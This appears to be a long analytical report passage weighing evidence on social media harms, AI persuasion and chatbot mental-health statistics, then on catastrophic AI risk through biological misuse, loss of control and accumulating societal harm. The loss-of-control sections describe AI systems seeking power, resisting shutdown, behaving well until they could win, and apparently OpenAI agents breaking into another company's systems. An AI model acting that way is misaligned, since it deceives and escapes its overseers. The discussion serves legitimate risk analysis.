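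Differences between countries are a further difficulty for the historical claim. According to Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre (2026), which publishes the World Happiness Report, young people's well-being has fallen most in English-speaking countries, although young people elsewhere use social media about as much. The report's editors observe that outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness has not declined relative to adults'. Social media could still be a cause, because it might do damage only in combination with something else, such as weak ties to family and neighbours. In that case the other factor would also be a cause, and a government might do better to address it.

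School may be one such factor. The World Happiness Report's second chapter finds that, for girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from low to high school belonging is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use. Across 47 countries, the ratio is six to one. These are correlations too, and the two factors may not be separate. If phones keep friends apart, as Haidt and Rausch think, some of the loss of belonging is an effect of social media.

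Some harms can be established without a controlled trial. In 2022, Snapchat received about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish intimate images. In a survey by a former Meta consultant, Arturo Béjar, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. Haidt and Rausch multiply such rates by the number of American teenagers and conclude that direct harms probably number over 10 million a year. The total is rough because it applies survey answers from around the world to one country. But each case has a victim and usually an offender, so the cause is much clearer than for a general drop in mood.

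Much of the remaining disagreement is about the standard of proof. Haidt and Rausch present their case as a civil trial, in which a jury goes by the balance of the evidence, and argue that parents and governments have to decide now. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute replied in another chapter, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026), that when communicating a complex field, "it is crucial to be honest about shortcomings and uncertainties". In *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025), whose senior author is Przybylski, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues trace the confusion over social media to persistent weaknesses in method, which they want to correct before a wave of similar research on AI begins. Someone could accept every number above and side with either camp, depending on whether they think it is worse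 to restrict a harmless product or to leave a harmful one alone.

### What trials on individuals miss

A trial that vaccinates a few hundred volunteers scattered across a city shows only how well the vaccine protects the people who get it. To measure herd immunity, researchers have to vaccinate whole towns and compare them with unvaccinated towns.

A trial of quitting social media can go wrong in the same way. Suppose social media lowers teenagers' mood by four points, one because their own scrolling cuts into their sleep and three because their friends' scrolling leaves them with nobody to meet after school. If a researcher pays a few pupils in each school to quit, they get their sleep back but still have nobody to meet. The other pupils have nobody to meet either, so the researcher finds a difference of one point between the groups instead of the full four. The difference may be even smaller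 if the quitters feel left out, as the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment feared.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates network effects with an American experiment in which Facebook let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The users' own response accounted for 60,000 extra votes, and the effect on their friends added another 280,000. Counting only the direct response would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. Orben is a co-author of the paper, so doubting Haidt's conclusions does not require faith in small trial results.

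Quitting may also fail to undo the effects of years of use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly change, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. A trial can also end too early. Smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a study that ended then would make smoking look good for them. Most of these problems bias the result towards zero, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that a trial can also exaggerate an effect.

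Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend assigning whole friendship networks, online communities or towns to one condition or the other. They name the University of Cambridge's IRL trial on teenagers' mental health as one that uses a group design. Social media companies have tested new features in this way for years, yet academics working with Meta on political effects assigned individuals. Group trials need more participants because people in the same group resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information. If 2% of the variation in distress lies between schools and researchers measure 200 pupils in each, they need about five times (1 + 199 × 0.02) as many pupils as a trial that assigns individuals. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would then take about 8,000 pupils in each condition instead of 1,600, or 40 schools per condition.

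Until results from such trials are available, the network argument explains how a study could find a small effect even if the harm is large, but it does not show that this is happening. Haidt and Rausch, in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, say that the benefits could be even stronger if a whole school district stopped using social media, since pupils would have more time together in person. That is a reasonable guess, but if they used it to dismiss every disappointing trial, their claim would be impossible to test.

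### Public knowledge and democracy

Evidence of political harm is weaker. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed some users' feeds and compared them with other users' feeds. One group saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, another saw fewer reshared posts, and a third saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the algorithm. The changes clearly affected what people saw but had small and inconsistent effects on their attitudes. Seeing fewer like-minded posts did not reduce affective polarization (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

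Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that these results cannot settle how Facebook affects a country. Participants with chronological feeds still saw what their friends had found through the algorithm, and their networks reflected years of recommendations. In an independent experiment on X, researchers used a browser add-on to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed, and the effects on polarization were larger than in the Meta studies. In another experiment on X, switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed changed people's political views, but switching the other way did not. If that result holds up, trials that remove the algorithm will tend to miss its effect.

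Researchers have also used the uneven spread of social media to estimate its effects on trust, hate crimes and support for populist parties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues judge the evidence on polarization, extremism and voting the least clear of all. The extra votes on Facebook also show that a network can spread something most people approve of.

With AI, the worry is that chatbots will become better than people at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders won cash prizes.

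| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points gained over a neutral chat | Further lead of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI as a training tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
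| Professional canvassers | A week's notice and long experience | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p over the comparison group, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to short, slow messages, it only tied with the debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of checkable claims closely predicted persuasion. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. This is the most direct evidence of a threat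 to public knowledge, because it means an honest campaign has no built-in advantage over a dishonest one. AI could also leave people better informed, since some of the models were more accurate on average than the humans.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Participants had volunteered for paid studies, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is more attention than most campaigns get. A lasting shift in public opinion would therefore probably require repeated conversations with persuasive AI. Many people already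 talk to chatbots every week, although mostly not to ones instructed to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build the models could gain influence over both sides of a debate by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

### Distress, reliance and skill among AI users

The most widely quoted figures on harm from chatbots come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had put weekly users at 800 million earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. That makes about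 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

OpenAI's figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Among 800 million people, many would have psychotic symptoms or suicidal thoughts in any given week even without the chatbot, and some may turn to it because they are already unwell. Others may have got help sooner because it gave them a crisis line number. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar non-users, or give people different versions and see who gets worse. OpenAI's figures include neither comparison. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help, but OpenAI did not measure that either.

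Rare conditions are also hard to count. Among a million users, 0.07% is 700 people, and if the detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough genuine cases, and that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve. The system will also miss people, including those who become dependent on the chatbot without writing anything alarming. The figures could therefore be too high for acute crises and too low for slow harm.

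A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user says could make a delusion worse. OpenAI trains its models to avoid affirming delusional beliefs, and it tested them on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. By its automated scoring, an earlier version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them and the updated version in 92%. On conversations that showed emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. It also wrote and scored the tests itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of responses. The tests measure what the chatbot writes, not what happens to users afterwards. But they show that one update can greatly change the responses of a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Systemic accounts of AI risk emphasise this kind of common exposure.

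One concern is that professionals lose skills they no longer practise, as the clinicians in the tumour-detection study cited in the *International AI Safety Report* seem to have done. A before-and-after difference could also have other causes, such as a change in the patients or a heavier workload, and a comparison group of clinicians who had never had the aid would help to rule these out. Patients may still be better off with the aid if it always works. The loss of skill harms them when the aid fails or a hospital has to work without it, so it would reduce resilience even if average results improved.

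People might also learn by practising with an AI system that is better than they are, as board-game players have. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of their debaters eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters then made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. Eight hours is a short course, and the experiment did not test whether debaters would lose their skill if they let the AI argue for them.

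### Why evidence comes late

Allcott and colleagues ran their trial in the autumn of 2020 and published the results on mood in April 2025. In the meantime Facebook and Instagram reduced the amount of political content in their feeds, so the products had changed somewhat since the trial.

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that evidence of these harms comes late for reasons beyond the usual slowness of academic research. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of their paper, a cycle begins when companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to universities and charities. Independent scientists have less money and often cannot get the companies' data, so good causal evidence comes too late. Without it, governments find it hard to regulate, and companies have even less reason to study safety. Some executives have allegedly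 refused to pay for safety research until they see causal evidence, which they also decline to fund. Matias points out that the products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so a study may be out of date before publication.

Orben and Matias propose registries where the public can report harms, like those for polluted rivers and car crashes. They also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold at which researchers may start testing remedies while still studying the harm. A panel of experts or affected people would set the threshold, and it would drop further if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests. They also draw on green chemistry, where an independent body ranks chemicals by their potential for harm, which gives manufacturers a reason to develop safer ones.

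Registries would help scientists notice problems early, but they could not show how common a problem is. Reports would rise after a television documentary even if nothing else changed. People also fail to report what they cannot see. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which discusses Matias's idea, gives the example of someone who unknowingly pays more than others for the same service. The lower threshold is easier to defend because it permits a test, not a ban. Rose's distinction still applies, so testing an added measure should require more evidence than testing the removal of a feature.

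### The charge of moral panic

Sociologists call public alarm that far exceeds the actual danger a moral panic. Adults have raised the alarm over novels, comics, television and video games, and each time the young turned out better than they feared. Critics of Haidt and Twenge can add that distress has many causes and that a new technology is easy to blame. A panic can also do harm, since parents may take away a lonely teenager's main source of friends and governments may focus on phones and neglect schools. An essay published by Flux reports that a prominent believer in the link between social media and distress compared denying it to denying that people cause climate change. The evidence for that link is far weaker than the evidence for human-caused climate change.

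Past false alarms are a reason for caution, but they do not show that the present alarm is false, and adults were right about cigarettes. Haidt and Rausch also reply that this time young people themselves are complaining. In a Harris Poll they cite in After Babel, nearly half of respondents born from about 1996 to 2011 wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented. Surveys of parents are weaker evidence, since parents would also be worried in a panic. Young people may have absorbed their parents' worries, but their complaints are harder to dismiss because they use the products for several hours a day.

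Another reply is that the companies' own researchers were worried. In a 2020 study code-named Project Mercury, Meta asked randomly selected people to stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative" about the company. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real for any trial of this kind. People who have read that Facebook makes them miserable may expect to feel better without it and then say that they do, so a panic could produce some of the evidence for itself.

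Allcott and colleagues tried to reduce bias from participants' expectations by having both groups quit, and they found a smaller effect than most earlier trials. Expectations may therefore explain some of the effect in those trials, although differences in age and in the length of the break could also explain the gap. The Facebook result was small but statistically significant.

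## How the catastrophic framing explains harm from AI

People who hold the catastrophic framing describe, step by step, how an AI catastrophe could happen and estimate how likely each step is. They have no cases to count because no such catastrophe has happened, whereas researchers can run trials on social media because so many people already use it. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve either misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do mass harm, or loss of control, in which the system itself does the harm while pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

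### Misuse

Attacks with biological weapons are very rare, partly because few of the people who want to kill on a large scale know how to do it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will remove this protection. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he wrote that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thinks that if many such people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it.

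In one catastrophic scenario, a developer trains a model capable enough in biology to guide a novice through a project he could not manage alone. A hostile person gets access to it, and its safeguards fail, perhaps because he disguises his questions. He then has to obtain materials, make the advice work in a laboratory, and produce and release a pathogen. The pathogen then has to spread faster than health authorities can contain it.

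The attack fails if any of these steps fails. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, calculates that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of overall success. She concludes that an unskilled attacker's odds would remain extremely low even if AI helped with some steps. But if AI raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%, which is still low for one attacker but almost six times as high. The increase matters more if many people try. An attacker can also improve his odds by repeating a failed step until his money or secrecy runs out, although a novice's chance at some steps may be far below 50%.

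### Loss of control

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarises the second route in four steps. People build AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals on their own. People do not work out how to give the agents goals compatible with human welfare. The agents are very competent, so they gain the power to achieve their goals. They then control the future and direct it against human interests.

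The third step needs the most explanation, because it is not obvious why a computer program would seek power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argues that power helps with almost any goal. An agent that has to maximise a company's profits, for example, would do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off, so it could resist people without hating them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

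Such a system could pay people to work for it, persuade or blackmail them, influence politics, or sell useful services until people depended on it. Carlsmith does not assume it would succeed. He expects less capable systems to fail first, perhaps by stealing money or seizing infrastructure, in ways that people can contain. Companies might then recall products and governments might ban some systems, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear plants.

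He gives several reasons why correction might still come too late. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, their abilities could grow faster than people can learn from each failure. Safe systems may also cost more or perform worse, so that cautious companies fall behind reckless ones. And a system might behave well for years because it would otherwise be caught, and misbehave only once it could win.

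Both routes have an identifiable trigger, such as the release of a pathogen or the moment when a system escapes control. Few people could cause or prevent the disaster, mainly the attacker, the companies that train the most capable models and the governments that oversee them. Events also move quickly, and the harm may be impossible to reverse. A company can change a harmful feed after ten years of complaints, but nobody can recall a virus, and it may be impossible to switch off a system that has prepared for the attempt. Some versions do not fit this pattern. Carlsmith's argument, for example, does not need a sudden takeover by one system, since many separate failures could add up to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls the abrupt route decisive and contrasts it with a gradual, accumulative one.

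### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the loss-of-control argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070. He gave each one a probability conditional on all the earlier ones being true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
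| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
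| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the overall estimate most. On the third, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous tendencies unless a system actively hid them. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humanity losing control of its future.

He called his numbers subjective and unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six original figures in place, so readers can't tell which premise had changed his mind.

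### Whether long chains mislead

Carlsmith discusses several ways a chain like this can make the final figure too low. People hesitate to call any uncertain claim 95% likely, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%, even if the longer list describes the same story in more detail. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

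People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. Estimating the fifth premise means picturing a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite earlier warnings. Governments in that world have probably responded badly so far, so the premise should seem more likely than it does today. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity and not for profit, so Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound and says he would probably add a percentage point or two.

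Other biases push the figure up. A detailed story can persuade people because it is vivid, though every added detail makes it less likely. Carlsmith acknowledged that he sensed such specific visions of the future are generally wrong. Shortening the argument doesn't remove this problem, because a single claim such as "AI will escape human control" depends on several unstated conditions. Carlsmith also noted that the people he discussed these issues with most were heavily selected for being worried about them.

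As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reversed the wording so that each premise described things going well. He conceded that this was a weak test because he was already used to his first set of numbers. Someone who had never seen them would provide a better test.

The same doubts apply to Olvera's estimate, which is so low partly because she counted seven steps and gave each a 50% chance. A sceptic who dismisses Carlsmith's 5% as a product of guesses therefore has to be equally careful about using her figure to show that AI-assisted attacks are nearly impossible.

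### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive AI. Their argument that AI will destroy humanity has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to say which premise fails and why. They describe four main ways a premise could fail.

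| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Progress has been quick, and millions of merely human-level systems could be dangerous | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each country or company gains by continuing while others stop | Using accidents to win support for a ban |
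| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI systems do not lead them to destroy humanity | People and AI systems may compete for resources and control | Cooperating with AI systems and treating them well |
| Oversight | People can always detect and disable dangerous systems | Safety has to be almost perfect for a very long time | Better monitoring and shutdown tools |

The difficulty with oversight is that small risks accumulate. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be about 63%. Cappelen and colleagues add that when a system seems safe, developers tend to make it more powerful, which creates new dangers. However, almost any constant risk, including that of nuclear war, becomes a near certainty over a few thousand years. The argument depends on whether people could keep lowering the risk, which nobody knows.

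The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It falls to one in 10,000 if each layer has a 90% chance of working, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think that the difficulties with these stories make the most optimistic figures unreasonable, and that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Even a sceptic who is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful has to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if it did, to keep the risk below 5%.

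This changes who has to defend an assumption, but multiplying the probabilities has the same weakness here as in Carlsmith's estimate. A fifth survival story with a 50% chance would halve the moderate estimate to about 3%. The two results also measure different things. Carlsmith estimated the risk up to 2070 and counted permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years and do not count a future as one if AI systems rule but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

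They also conclude from the second story that a safety measure that prevents a serious accident might also prevent the alarm that would have led to a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one avoids immediate harm and may make little difference to the chance of a ban. But they want researchers to prepare to use accidents and near misses as arguments for stopping dangerous work.

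### What novices managed in a laboratory

None of these calculations rests on observed catastrophes, but researchers can test individual steps of the misuse route. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

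Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they used was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded in growing human cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the internet group), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

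The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had little power to detect a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit but make a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

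Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology tasks on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). On one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with AI evidently did much worse than the models could do alone.

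One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and watching. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Another explanation is that the models often gave incorrect advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they examined the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The models of 2026 were more accurate. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model gets both right.

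If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date, because a new model can give better advice as soon as it is released. Tacit knowledge would be a more lasting barrier, though automation could weaken that too. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory, though few attackers have access to one.

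If AI made novices more successful in the laboratory, the risk of an attack would not rise by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their estimate is a judgement too, but it accounts for the other barriers an attacker faces.

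### What developers concluded from their own tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make biological weapons. A company may be unable to rule this out because its tests show that a model gives real help, or because its tests are too weak to show that it doesn't.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the trials with human participants. Anthropic found no significant help in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, and an eight-person laboratory trial in 2025 found no evidence of help either. In a later controlled trial, participants scored 2.53 times as high with the company's Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. These results fit the view that more capable models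 help more, but the trials measured different things, so they do not form a trend line.

Small trials can also produce false reassurance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test comparing how much an early version of the company's model Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection reported that neither model gave material help, but also that the study was small, was not statistically significant and contained a large outlier. The study could therefore have missed a real effect. Participants also only wrote plans, so the test did not measure whether those plans would work.

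### AI as a normal technology

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that criticism of the catastrophic framing gets much less attention from academics than from the media. One of the most developed alternatives is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by organisations. Adoption can stay slow even when invention is fast, because organisations have to retrain staff, redesign work and satisfy regulators. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power because their owners had to rebuild them around it.

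Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness also protects people. An organisation would not normally hand critical decisions to a system that had not worked reliably on less important ones, so dangerous behaviour would show up while the damage was still small. They favour placing defences against misuse outside the model. A model that helps write an email lacks the information to determine whether the sender is a fraudster, but the recipient's email provider can look for signs of fraud.

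People who worry about loss of control can reply that a deceptive system would pass the small tests and misbehave only after it had gained enough power. A company under competitive pressure might also skip some of the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for systems that fail openly and for industries with strict safety rules, such as aviation.

The laboratory trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what a model can do and what people can do with it, since models that outscored experts on written tests did not significantly help novices finish the laboratory work. Institutions have begun to adapt. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government has tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA. These responses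 came before any known AI-assisted biological attack, partly because researchers and companies had warned of one. The adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect may therefore depend on people taking the catastrophic framing seriously.

But slow adoption offers less protection against misuse than against accidents. A hospital may need years to introduce a new AI model, whereas an attacker can use it on the day of its release. The attacker still has to do the physical work, so the danger depends on how much of it better advice and automation can replace. No published trial has yet tested whether 2026 models help novices complete the laboratory tasks, and such a trial would do more to settle this part of the dispute than another written test.

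The evidence for loss of control is thinner. In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Carlsmith expected failures like this before any catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous behaviour to appear early, but they disagree with him about whether people will correct its causes before a more capable system fails in the same way.

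## Whether gradual harms can add up to a catastrophe

A catastrophe caused by the release of a pathogen has a clear beginning, whereas diffuse harms such as distrust or lost skills may go on for decades without any disaster. If diffuse harms could weaken a society until it collapsed, people who hold either framing would have a reason to worry about them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that this could happen. Several other writers describe slow routes to catastrophe that look similar but work differently.

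### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the usual view that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or irreversible decline. She attributes this view to Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes any combination of events that is merely bad in total.

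Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many less severe disruptions over time. Together they reduce society's resilience until some further event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission does very little but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

To compare the hypotheses, she uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. She follows a disturbance through four stages. First, something goes wrong in one place. Second, the effects spread to whatever depends on it. Third, the effects grow as one failure overloads other parts, or as they return to their source and make it worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further each time. Fourth, past a threshold, the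 whole system changes abruptly.

A superintelligent system would be a single source of disruption with access to nearly everything, and nothing would slow it down once it started. Ordinary AI systems each disturb a few institutions, so the damage has to build up and spread between institutions to cause a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but in her account society is less able to correct itself at each new disruption.

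She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The United States and China lead rival economic blocs.

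In this scenario, civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust what they hear, so efforts to restore order fail. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors because conditions are so unusual. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

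### Whether the second hypothesis reconciles the two camps

Researchers who worry about extinction and researchers who worry about bias, privacy or misinformation often treat their subjects as separate. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his concerns from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. He did not consider her concerns "existentially serious". If social harms can build up into an existential catastrophe, this separation is a mistake. A regulator who examines each kind of risk alone could also miss the danger from their combination.

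The accumulative hypothesis gives someone who cares mainly about extinction a reason to care about deepfakes and unemployment. It offers less to someone who opposes discrimination because it is unjust, since on this reasoning discrimination would matter only as far as it contributed to a collapse. Even if both people accepted the hypothesis, they could disagree about which problem to fix first. A feed that made 250,000 people depressed would be a great harm, yet it might reduce a society's resilience less than a flaw in power station software that had so far hurt nobody.

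### What the argument depends on

Accumulated harms could make the same event more dangerous by lowering a society's resilience. For example, if resilience starts at 100, digital harms remove 5 points a year, and repairs, new laws and better habits restore 3, resilience falls by 2 points a year and reaches 60 after 20 years.

Suppose also that a shock such as a long blackout across a continent destroys any society whose resilience is 60 or lower. A stronger society survives it and returns to its previous course. The society in this example would survive the shock in the first years, but after year 20 the shock would destroy it. If the chance of such a shock is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

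These numbers are invented, and small changes in them change the result a lot. In the table, only the recovery varies. The annual damage stays at 5 points and the chance of a shock at 2%.

| Points recovered each year | When resilience reaches 60 | Chance of collapse within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | After about 13 years | 52% |
| 3 | After 20 years | 45% |
| 4 | After 40 years | 18% |
| 5 | Never | 0% |

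If recovery equals damage, resilience stays at 100. Shocks arrive just as often, but none is fatal. The argument therefore depends on the difference between the rates of damage and recovery, and nobody has measured either for a whole society. Trials of social media measure participants' mood or opinions, not a society's capacity to get through a blackout.

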